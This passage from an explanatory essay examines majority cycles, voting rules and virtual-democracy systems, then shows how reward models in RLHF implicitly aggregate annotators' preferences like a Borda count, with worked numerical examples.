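| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections (less than 1%) lacked a Condorcet winner. Both American cases were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, the three majorities in the circle had margins of 225, 73 and 15 votes. In the Oakland election, the margins were 557, 299 and 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) adds that the Minneapolis circle might have disappeared if voters had been able to rank all five candidates. On this evidence, Mackie appears to be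 right about public elections.

The online polls are less reassuring, since about 26% of them had no Condorcet winner. Many were small, and in a small group ties can prevent a Condorcet winner even without a circle. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, had earlier found circles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes but only 2.1% of those with at least 100. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats things like cycling races and rankings of cities as elections. It found a Condorcet winner in 86% of its cases overall but only 37% of the city rankings. Ties explain some of that gap too, because another 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none.

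Mayoral elections may therefore be a poor guide to what decision-making software would face. They have many voters and few candidates, and parties have usually filtered the candidates beforehand. Miller points out that a short ballot can be free of circles even when the longer list of possible options contains many. He also argues that circles are nearly unavoidable when a group divides something up. Suppose 10,000 euros must be divided among three equally large staircases, and all residents want as much as possible for their own staircase.

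| Division | Staircase 1 | Staircase 2 | Staircase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Q | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| R | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |

Two staircases prefer Q to P, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer P to R. Whichever division the software picks, two staircases can do better at the expense of the third. This problem would arise routinely when software divides a budget, unless residents also care about fairness or about one another.

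### Options along a line

Public elections probably avoid circles largely because voters see the candidates in a similar way. The economist Duncan Black (1948) worked out the simplest case, in which the options lie along a line, such as amounts of money or positions from left to right. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Black proved that majority circles are then impossible. If the number of voters is odd, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has fewer than half of the voters on each side.

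The vote on the monthly charge fits this description. With three options, single-peakedness only requires that nobody ranks the middle one last, and here nobody ranks the middle option, the 10-euro rise, last. If the 100 members line up by their favourite amount, the 50th and 51st both favour B. The options in the three-member circle cannot be arranged on a line this way, because each is somebody's last choice, so none can go in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking the possible arrangements as an exercise.

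Single-peaked preferences also offer a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that voters might rank the options in any order. Suppose every member names an amount and the cooperative adopts the median. A member who wants a rise of 30 euros when the median is 10 gains nothing by naming 60, because 30 is already above the median, and naming less than 10 could only move the result further from what she wants.

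Black's theorem guarantees that a majority favourite exists, but not that every voting rule will elect it. In the vote on the charge, preferences are single-peaked, yet plurality and the runoff both fail to elect B. The guarantee no longer holds once the options differ in more than one respect, for example if the members must decide at the same time how much to charge and whether larger flats should pay more. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that with two or more such dimensions, a suitable sequence of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other.

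Discussion may help prevent circular majority preferences by getting people to place the options along the same line. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean compared people's rankings before and after organised discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their results as consistent with this idea but adds that the question needs more work. If the idea is right, software that surveys members separately could find a circle that a meeting would have removed.

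### Votes as evidence

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied to Riker differently in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986). They argued that a populist doesn't have to define the popular will as whatever a voting rule produces. She can hold that some policies really are in the common interest, and that votes are fallible evidence about which ones. If two voting rules disagree, that is a reason to ask which is more reliable, as it would be with two thermometers, and doesn't show that there is no common interest.

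On this view, majority preferences still contain information when they form a circle. In Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If voters are judging who would do the job best, and are right more often than not, the 46-vote majority is the most likely of the three to be wrong. Ignoring that result leaves Hutchinson first.

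Like the jury theorem, the reply works only if there is a right answer that voters tend towards. There may be one if the members are judging whether a 10-euro rise will cover the repairs, but if they are choosing a colour for the stairwell, their votes may be evidence only of their own tastes.

### The rule inside the instruction

Riker's broad conclusion looks too strong. In nearly all of the public elections that Todd and Volić counted, one candidate could beat every other and could reasonably be called the majority's choice. But a narrower conclusion does hold. With three or more options, a system told to do what the majority wants must already contain a voting rule that somebody chose.

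This is true even of a system that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. That choice is defensible, but some people have long preferred the Borda count or a runoff, and May's theorem, which singles out majority rule for two options, doesn't settle the matter for three. The system also needs a rule for when majority preferences form a circle. Todd and Volić tried their own method and three established ones on the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. The established methods agreed with one another, apart from ties, but the new one picked the same winner in only six cases. (It may be seven, because one established method elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In Minneapolis that should be Yusra Arab, whose worst defeat was by 15 votes, but the paper's table gives a different winner.) The textbook chapter *Aggregation*, which covers how AI systems combine people's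 preferences, describes the choice of method as a value judgment.

The designers might try to avoid that judgment by letting the members vote on the rule. Suppose the members know how everybody feels about the monthly charge, and care only about that decision. The 40 who want no rise will favour plurality, the 35 who want 30 euros will favour the runoff, and the 25 who want 10 euros will favour electing the Condorcet winner. Each member will rank the rules in the same order as the charges they produce, so whichever of the three rules they use for this vote will win. The members would be more likely to agree if they chose the rule before anyone knew which decisions it would settle, which is a good reason to write it into the bylaws.

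## Automated systems built to follow popular preference

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the earliest working systems for following popular preference. The software chooses whom a self-driving car should hit when its brakes have failed and somebody will die whatever it does. The researchers intended it only for cases that neither engineering nor the law can settle. Moral philosophers don't agree on principles for such cases, so the researchers used public opinion instead. They also proved a theorem that seems to imply that almost any familiar voting rule would select the software's answer, which would make the choice of rule unnecessary.

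The design was an early form of virtual democracy, which replaces votes with predictions. Researchers have since tried similar designs on food donations and, with language models, on city budgets and policy debates. How closely such a system follows popular preference depends on how accurately it predicts individuals' preferences and how it handles disagreements among them.

### Four steps from opinions to a decision

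The first step is to ask people to compare pairs of options. Noothigattu and colleagues took their data from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes of an accident and asked which they preferred. A session had 13 such comparisons, and the data included 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described each outcome by 23 numbers, which recorded whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as girls, male athletes and dogs.

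The second step is to learn a model of each person. The model for person $i$ is a list of 23 weights, $\beta_i$, one for each number. Multiplying the weights by the numbers that describe an outcome $x$ and adding up the results gives $\beta_i \cdot x$, the average utility of that outcome to that person. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the model adds some random variation around the average. The probability that the person prefers $x$ to another outcome $z$ is then

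$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a difference in average utility of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 84% and a difference of 2 into 98%. The software looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

The third step combines the 1.3 million models into one by averaging their weights. A car with failed brakes has a fraction of a second to choose, which is too little time to run them all. In the fourth step, at the moment of decision, the software uses the averaged weights to calculate the utility of each available outcome and picks the outcome with the highest value.

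The reported accuracy measures only how much is lost by averaging the individual models. On 3,000 test cases, the researchers compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes to choose from and 95.1% of cases with ten. This doesn't show that the individual models predicted each person's preferences correctly. The researchers couldn't test whether the system's decisions matched the group's preference, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen together.

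The researchers could test it on artificial voters, whose preferences they had set themselves. With 20 such voters and five options, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter produced the correct winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons per voter. Real visitors supplied about 14 comparisons each, which the researchers acknowledge may be too few. They add that Kim and colleagues later predicted the Moral Machine answers more accurately by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers also help to model other people.

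### Why the voting rule seems not to matter

The paper's Theorem 4.1 connects the fourth step to voting, although the step doesn't look like an election. The theorem covers every rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. May used the first two conditions for majority rule. A rule is monotonic if moving a winning option up on some ballots can't make it lose or make a losing option win. Plurality, the Borda count and many other rules meet all three conditions. According to the theorem, under the paper's preference models, the option with the highest average utility always wins or ties for first place under every such rule.

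The proof treats the averaged model as a description of an imaginary population whose members all have the same average utilities and differ only by random variation. If A has a higher average utility than B, then for any ranking that puts A above B, at least as many members hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B swapped.

Suppose some rule elects B and rejects A. Wherever the original ranking is more common than the altered one, swap A and B on the surplus ballots. These changes only move B up and A down, so by monotonicity B still wins and A still loses. But the new profile is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so by neutrality A must now win. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can elect B and reject A.

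The choice of voting rule still matters in real electorates, because they are rarely like the imaginary population in this result. In the cooperative's vote on the monthly charge, plurality elected A (no increase), although B (10 euros more) was the Condorcet winner. Suppose the software has learned every member's ranking perfectly and gives the first choice a utility of 2, the second 1 and the third 0. The averages are 0.80 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.95 for C (30 euros more). If the software describes the cooperative as 100 people who all have these average utilities, plurality elects B too. The members disagree as much as before, but averaging has removed their disagreement from the model, so the rules no longer produce different winners.

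The software has therefore chosen a voting rule in the third step. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the averages are the Borda scores divided by 100. Otherwise, the averages depend on how large each person's utilities are, and in this model they are larger for people who answer more consistently.

Suppose one member picks the lift over the playground in 98% of comparisons, which corresponds in the model to a utility difference of about 2.05. Three others pick the playground 70% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of only about 0.52 each, or 1.57 in total. The average favours the lift, although three of the four members usually prefer the playground. The first member may be more consistent because she cares more, or only because she paid closer attention. Such reversals were probably rare in the Moral Machine data, given the 98.2% agreement. They could be more common in a group like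 the cooperative, where the numbers are close and one bloc answers more consistently than the other.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, confirmed that the rules agree because of the preference model. They listed seven established rules that, on some profiles, elect one option and reject another that a majority likes at least as well, which can happen when majority preferences form a circle. Under preference models that rule out circles, the conflict disappears and many rules accept the same option. Fioravanti and colleagues consider this useful for designers, who can justify a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules. But with an averaged model, the rules give the same result for an imaginary population. A member who wanted no increase could reply that plurality, applied to the members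 themselves, would have given her what she wanted.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest keeping a few different models instead of a single average. This would preserve some of the disagreement, but their theorem would no longer apply, and the designers would again have to choose a rule. Feffer and colleagues have since argued that this kind of averaging can let a majority override a minority.

### Kidneys and food donations

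A parallel project used public opinion more cautiously. Kidney exchanges arrange donor swaps between patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood or tissue type. The matching software maximizes the number of transplants, and several sets of patients may tie for the maximum. Freedman and colleagues used public preferences only to break these ties. They asked 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare eight simplified types of patient. They used the answers to calculate a weight for each type, and the software broke ties by choosing the set of patients with the highest total weight. Public opinion could therefore influence who received a kidney without reducing the number of transplants.

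No voting takes place in this system, and Noothigattu and colleagues object to how it uses the weights. If people prefer a younger patient to an older one 90% of the time, the younger patient's weight is nine times as high, but treating the younger patient doesn't necessarily do nine times as much good. This matters when the software adds weights up. Suppose it must choose between two groups of three patients, one with weights of 9, 1 and 1, the other with weights of 3 each. It picks the first group, by 11 to 9. Yet the weights only record how often people preferred one type of patient to another, and the respondents never compared groups of three.

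The best-known practical use of virtual democracy was in Pittsburgh, where the non-profit 412 Food Rescue passes surplus food from donors to food pantries and similar groups. Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with it on WeBuildAI, a system that recommends which of several hundred organisations should receive each donation. In *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture on this research, Procaccia (2026) lists 23 participants: 3 employees, 6 donors, 8 recipients and 6 volunteers. They were far better informed than visitors to a website, and many answered up to 100 comparisons. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the resulting models predicted about 90% of the participants' pairwise choices.

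With so few voters, the system does not need to average them into one. It can predict each participant's ranking and combine the rankings with a Borda count. It was designed to support human decisions, so it recommends recipients and a person makes the final choice. Procaccia quotes a participant who called it "certainly more fair" than having somebody at a desk work out the allocation alone.

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng et al., 2019) gives a technical justification for using the Borda count. Kahng and colleagues examined which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They assumed that prediction errors follow the Mallows model, in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order.

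Suppose each such mistake halves the probability. With three options, the prediction puts two neighbouring options in the right order 67% of the time, and a person's first and last choices in the right order 76% of the time. Now suppose 52 members rank the options A, B, C and 48 rank them B, C, A.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Members who prefer A to B | 52 | 46 |
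| Borda points for A | 104 | 102 |
| Borda points for B | 148 | 121 |
| Borda points for C | 48 | 78 |

A majority prefers A to B, but the predictions tend to show the opposite. The 52 who prefer A rank it next to B, where prediction errors are common, while the 48 who prefer B rank the two at opposite ends. If the proportions stay the same, the predictions become almost certain to show the wrong majority as the group grows. The Borda count puts the options in the same order whether it uses the true rankings or the predicted ones. Kahng and colleagues proved that it is generally robust to such errors, provided the true scores are far enough apart. They also proved that no rule is robust in the same way if it always follows head-to-head majorities when these form a consistent ranking.

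In this example, though, the stable answer is B, and a majority prefers A. Tolerance of error is a good reason to use the Borda count with imperfect predictions, but it doesn't show whether B deserves to win. If the predictions were perfect, this reason would no longer apply.

### A policy trained to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* describes a system that invents its own option, a redistribution scheme, whereas the systems so far choose among existing options. In the game it used, groups of four players started with unequal sums and decided how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grew, and a scheme divided it among them. Koster and colleagues trained simulated players to imitate how people contributed and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a scheme that won as many simulated votes as possible. The resulting scheme partly made up for the unequal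 starting sums and gave little to players who could have contributed more.

Real people then played under this scheme and a rival one and voted between them, so the final test didn't depend on predictions. The vote is fairly convincing evidence that the scheme was popular, at least within the game. The cooperative's software could similarly draft budgets, test them on simulated members and put the best one to a real vote. But a system that writes the winning option has more influence than one that only counts votes, because members would never see the budgets it discarded.

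### Language models as substitute voters

The systems of 2017 to 2019 could predict preferences only over options described by a fixed list of features. Language models can read a proposal in ordinary words, and researchers have been testing whether they can also predict how a particular person would vote on it.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports an experiment with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election that he first published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the participants, then tested how well each model predicted the other half's choices using only characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

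The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, got 76.68% of the choices right, and three others scored around 70%. Guessing would give 50%. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than simply predicting that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where party loyalty is no help, with 65% to 77% accuracy.

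All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. The researchers had retrained the models on equal numbers of people from each group, so the difference doesn't come simply from having fewer conservatives in the experiment. It may come from the text companies first used to train the models.

Uneven accuracy can do more harm than low average accuracy. Suppose 52 of the cooperative's members want handrails and 48 want a playground. If the software predicts each member's preference correctly 80% of the time, it will count about 51 votes for the handrails on average, which is still a majority. If it predicts 90% of playground supporters correctly but only 70% of handrail supporters, its overall accuracy is about the same, but it will count only about 41 votes for the handrails, and the playground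 will win.

Predictions were more useful when added to real answers. Answers from a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. These results concern the 267 volunteers, who were not a representative sample of Brazilians.

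A choice between two policies is also much easier to predict than a complicated ballot. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created more than 50,000 AI voting personas in 363 voting scenarios, each by giving a language model a description of a real voter and telling it to fill in a ballot as that person would. The data came from the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and from a participatory budget in the Swiss city of Aarau in 2023. The Aarau ballot had 33 projects, and each voter distributed ten points among at least three of them.

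| Vote | Match with individual voters' choices |
|---|---|
| US elections, two options | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey before the vote | 28% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 5.68% |

These figures need careful reading, because a random guess would match half the time in a two-way election and far less often on the Aarau ballot. Even so, 5.68% is far too low for the persona's ballot to substitute for the voter's own. The personas' choices also changed with the ballot format much more than people's did. The same person's choices in two formats matched 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini, the most accurate of the language models.

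The overall results were much closer to the real ones than the individual ballots were, particularly under equal shares. This rule splits the budget equally among voters and spends each voter's share only on projects they supported. Under equal shares and a similar rule, the winning projects matched the real ones by 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule, which funds the most popular projects first.

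Part of the difference arises because equal shares funds more projects. In Aarau it funded 17, while the greedy rule would have funded 7. When Majumdar and colleagues counted the same number of winners for both rules, equal shares still did better by 22.8%. They explain that cheap projects need little support under equal shares, so they tend to win even when the ballots change. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* describes the study as showing that inaccurate estimates don't significantly affect results under such rules. That seems too strong when about 30% of the comparison doesn't match. A result that hardly depends on the ballots can also stay the same despite bad predictions without reflecting what people want.

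Majumdar and colleagues were most interested in people who don't vote. They removed voters with characteristics typical of abstainers, such as low political engagement, and added AI personas in their place. In one test with 252 voters, 126 had low engagement, and adding personas for 94 of them brought the result closer to the original. Under equal shares, the improvement was up to 50% greater than when the researchers did the same for randomly chosen voters. But all of these supposed abstainers had voted, because the researchers needed their ballots for comparison. Actual abstainers may differ from voters who share their characteristics. The researchers say they are not recommending that AI replace anyone who chooses to abstain.

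Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Current models might do better, but it is unclear by how much, because the type of model may not be the main limit. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, a conventional machine learning model matched individual choices slightly better than the language models did. Leaving out what voters had said about the kinds of project they favoured reduced the match by 18.1%, more than leaving out any other information. A newer model would still need this information, and the obvious way to get it is to ask the person.

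### Agents that take part while their users are away

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, where each user's AI agent interviews them about their views and keeps notes. The agent then joins debates on the user's behalf, either on request or on its own at regular intervals. In each debate it writes a short opinion for the user, may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the agents' proposed statements. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise compares chains of majorities. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates.

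The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each debate on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave interviews may have had more varied views. But agents with longer notes on their users didn't write more distinctive opinions, and neither did agents that users ran on outside software. Low and colleagues think the agents may be expressing the language model's usual view of a topic instead of using what they know about their users.

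If so, the agents' errors are correlated, as the members' errors were when they all relied on one inspector's report, and no voting rule can recover views that are missing from the ballots. Kahng and colleagues also found the Schulze method, among other rules, vulnerable even to independent errors. The site's software adds another source of error by placing each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return. Until then, the count includes preferences that neither the users nor their agents have expressed.

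Low and colleagues compared the statements that won on Habermolt with statements that a language model wrote in a single attempt after reading all the opinions. Two other language models judged which statement each agent would prefer. One judge chose Habermolt's statement 62% of the time and the other 93%, leaving out cases where a judge's answer depended on the order of the statements. Both figures favour Habermolt, but they differ so much that the size of its advantage is unclear, and nobody asked the users which statements they preferred. The winning statements also tended to be vague, with average scores of 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other on a scale from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Including details such as a deadline or who must act gives some agents a reason to rank a statement lower.

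The main safeguard is that users can correct what their agent has done. Each week, the site emails them about the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Correcting an agent's notes affects only future debates, so users have to find and fix earlier opinions one by one. This becomes more work as the agent joins more debates, although the reason to have an agent was to save users that work.

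## The voting rule inside training on human feedback

In virtual democracy the voting rule is fairly easy to find, because the software has to combine people's predicted votes at some point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has no such step. Trainers fit a single reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons, and this fitting resolves the disagreements. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, reports that all the leading AI laboratories use RLHF, so a voting rule hidden inside it affects far more people than one in software for food donations.

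### From comparisons to scores

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses from a language model, and picks the better one. After collecting many such choices from many people, the trainers fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a person prefers $y$ to another response $z$ with probability

$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(z)}}$$

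The probability that a rater chooses the higher-scoring response depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2. The trainers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{k\,r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the response's score and $k$ sets how strongly training favours high scores.

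The formula describes one person whose answers vary at random. If annotators disagree because they have different values, no such person exists. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the fitted scores belong to a "mythical user".

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that this mythical user ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would. This ranking results from fitting the reward model, without training it to imitate a voting rule as researchers have done with other networks. The result assumes that the trainers compare every pair of responses equally often, that they have unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model can give each response any score independently of the others.

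If a response's score is slightly too low, the model predicts that the response wins less often than it does, and raising the score improves the fit. The fitting stops when every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because the predicted win rate rises with the score, a response with a higher actual win rate gets a higher score. A response's average win rate is its Borda count in another form, because each Borda point on a ballot stands for one opponent that the response beats. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

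The theorem covers anything that influences annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. For example, in one dataset, some annotators were asked to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When trainers pool the two sets of answers, they combine the two criteria as if they were the preferences of two groups of voters.

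### A majority of 51

Suppose 100 people compare responses A, B and C. Of these, 51 rank them A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are 102 for A, 149 for B and 49 for C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula gives scores of about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Preference | Share of people | Reward model's prediction |
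|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model predicts the wrong percentage for every pair, and for A and B it is also wrong about which one most people prefer. But its average for each response is right. For A, the predicted 33% and 69% average 51%, and both true figures are 51%.

If the language model originally produced the three responses equally often, training with $k = 1$ makes it produce B 58% of the time, A 29% and C 13%. With $k = 5$, it produces B 97% of the time.

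One can defend B as a compromise because nobody ranks it last, whereas 49 people rank A last. If each step in a ranking is worth the same to everyone, B also gives the most total satisfaction. For a chatbot that answers strangers, it seems sensible to avoid a response that nearly half of them like least. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability, and report the standard criticism that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

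It can also override much larger majorities. In this example, A wins only if its supporters make up more than two thirds of the group. With ten responses, if the majority still ranks A first and B second while the minority ranks B first and A last, A needs over 90% to win. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a case they call counterintuitive, where three of five people rank blue first and the Borda count still picks red.

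C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Everyone prefers B to C, so C has no claim to win, yet without it A would beat B by 51 to 49. The result also depends on how often C appears. If the trainers draw responses unevenly, a response's score follows its chance of beating a randomly drawn one, and A wins if C makes up less than 2% of the draws. Whoever generates the responses is therefore choosing the candidates in an election, probably without thinking of it that way.

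Language models make this worse because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and each counts as another opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Designers then have to decide which responses count as close.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 48 of the 51 falsely rank C above B, A wins 102 to 101. A paid annotator probably has little reason to misreport and can't see how others have answered, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have a reason.

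B's victory doesn't by itself seem undemocratic, since a group could reasonably choose the Borda count. But in RLHF the rule can apply without anyone having chosen it, and the list of options depends on what a language model happened to write. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest at least making the disagreement visible by estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In their experiments, they used this to identify conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. Marking down responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

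### Majorities of labels and majorities of people

Trainers can change the winner from B to A without changing the formula, through a step that looks like routine data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. The data then record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, but not how close the votes were. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A ranks first.

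Collecting only one label for each pair has a related effect. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a proof by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF follows pairwise majorities and picks Condorcet winners in this case. This is compatible with the Borda result because a pair's only label is also the majority of its labels. The guarantee therefore applies to the labels that trainers collected, which may not match what most people in the sampled group prefer. If a different randomly chosen person judges each of the three pairs, B wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time, while A wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle.

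### When scores depend on shared features

A reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest version in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can violate two axioms. The first is Pareto optimality, the unanimity condition from Arrow's theorem, which here requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. The second is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to match the ranking formed by head-to-head majorities whenever that ranking is consistent and some choice of weights can reproduce it.

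Their proof uses an example like this one, in which responses differ in detail and warmth. Of 100 people, 60 like both qualities equally, and the other 40 dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Rank for the 60 | Rank for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | first | third |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | second | second |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | third | first |

The best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Detail alone can produce that spacing, so warmth gets a weight of zero. We then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of response 3 has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth than the original. The 60 prefer this copy because it gains more warmth than it loses detail, and the 40 prefer it because it is less detailed. But the copies are so similar to the originals that the weights hardly change. The reward model's scores still depend almost entirely on detail, so it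 scores the copy lower than the original, even though all 100 people prefer the copy.

The harm here is tiny, and a large group of annotators will rarely be unanimous. Halpern and colleagues treat the axiom as a minimum requirement, which every standard voting rule meets when the options share no features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a more worrying interpretation, in which the voters are principles, one ranking responses by helpfulness and another by lack of toxicity. A violation then means that a response can earn a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

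Taking a majority vote on each pair first can restore majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues proved that with weighted features, any rule based only on majorities sometimes violates Pareto optimality (PO). They designed a rule, Leximax Copeland subject to PO, that satisfies both axioms. It builds a ranking step by step, so trainers could not simply add it to software that minimises prediction error.

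Hollender and Kraiczy kept the usual kind of fitting and asked whether a more flexible reward model would help. They found that Pareto optimality can still fail when the scores come from polynomials of any fixed degree or from small neural networks. They explain that fitting has a limited capacity, and that common comparisons and comparisons between very different responses use most of it, which leaves little for a near-copy that is slightly warmer. For weighted features, they could restore Pareto optimality by changing the data, in an idealised case where the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. Majority consistency could still fail. These proofs show that violations are possible, but not how often a large reward model makes them.

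### Circles among many responses

No set of scores can reproduce majority preferences that form a circle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that circles are the only obstacle of this kind. They also proved that with at least three annotators, the chance of a circle somewhere approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing number of annotators, but three are enough.)

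Circles were very rare in public elections, but those elections had few candidates, while a language model can answer one prompt in a vast number of ways. The proof also assumes that annotators draw their rankings at random and that every ranking has some chance of being drawn. If people's preferences were instead single-peaked along one line, such as from cautious to blunt, Black's theorem would rule out circles for any number of responses.

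A circle among bad responses does no harm if one good response beats them all. But Liu and colleagues found that, under the same random model, such a response also becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, its probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it.

A crude reward model can hide circular preferences by treating different responses as the same. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into the part caused by missing differences between responses and the part caused by preferences that no scores can fit. Richer features reduce the first part and tend to increase the second. In their experiments on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at a middle level of detail.

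These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the reward model and the data.

| Result | Reward model | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | any score for any response | every pair equally often, unlimited labels | follows the Borda count |
| Xiao and colleagues | as Dong and colleagues report it, no restriction stated | one label per pair | follows majorities |
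| Ge and colleagues | weighted features | everyone's full ranking | can go against majorities and even unanimous preferences |
| Hollender and Kraiczy | weighted features | evenly spread comparisons of equal size | respects unanimous preferences, but not always majorities |
| Liu and colleagues | any score for any response | random rankings of many responses | almost certainly cannot match every majority |

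### How much benefit is lost

One can also judge a method by how much people benefit on average. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people get half of what was possible. Researchers usually calculate distortion for the population where it is highest.

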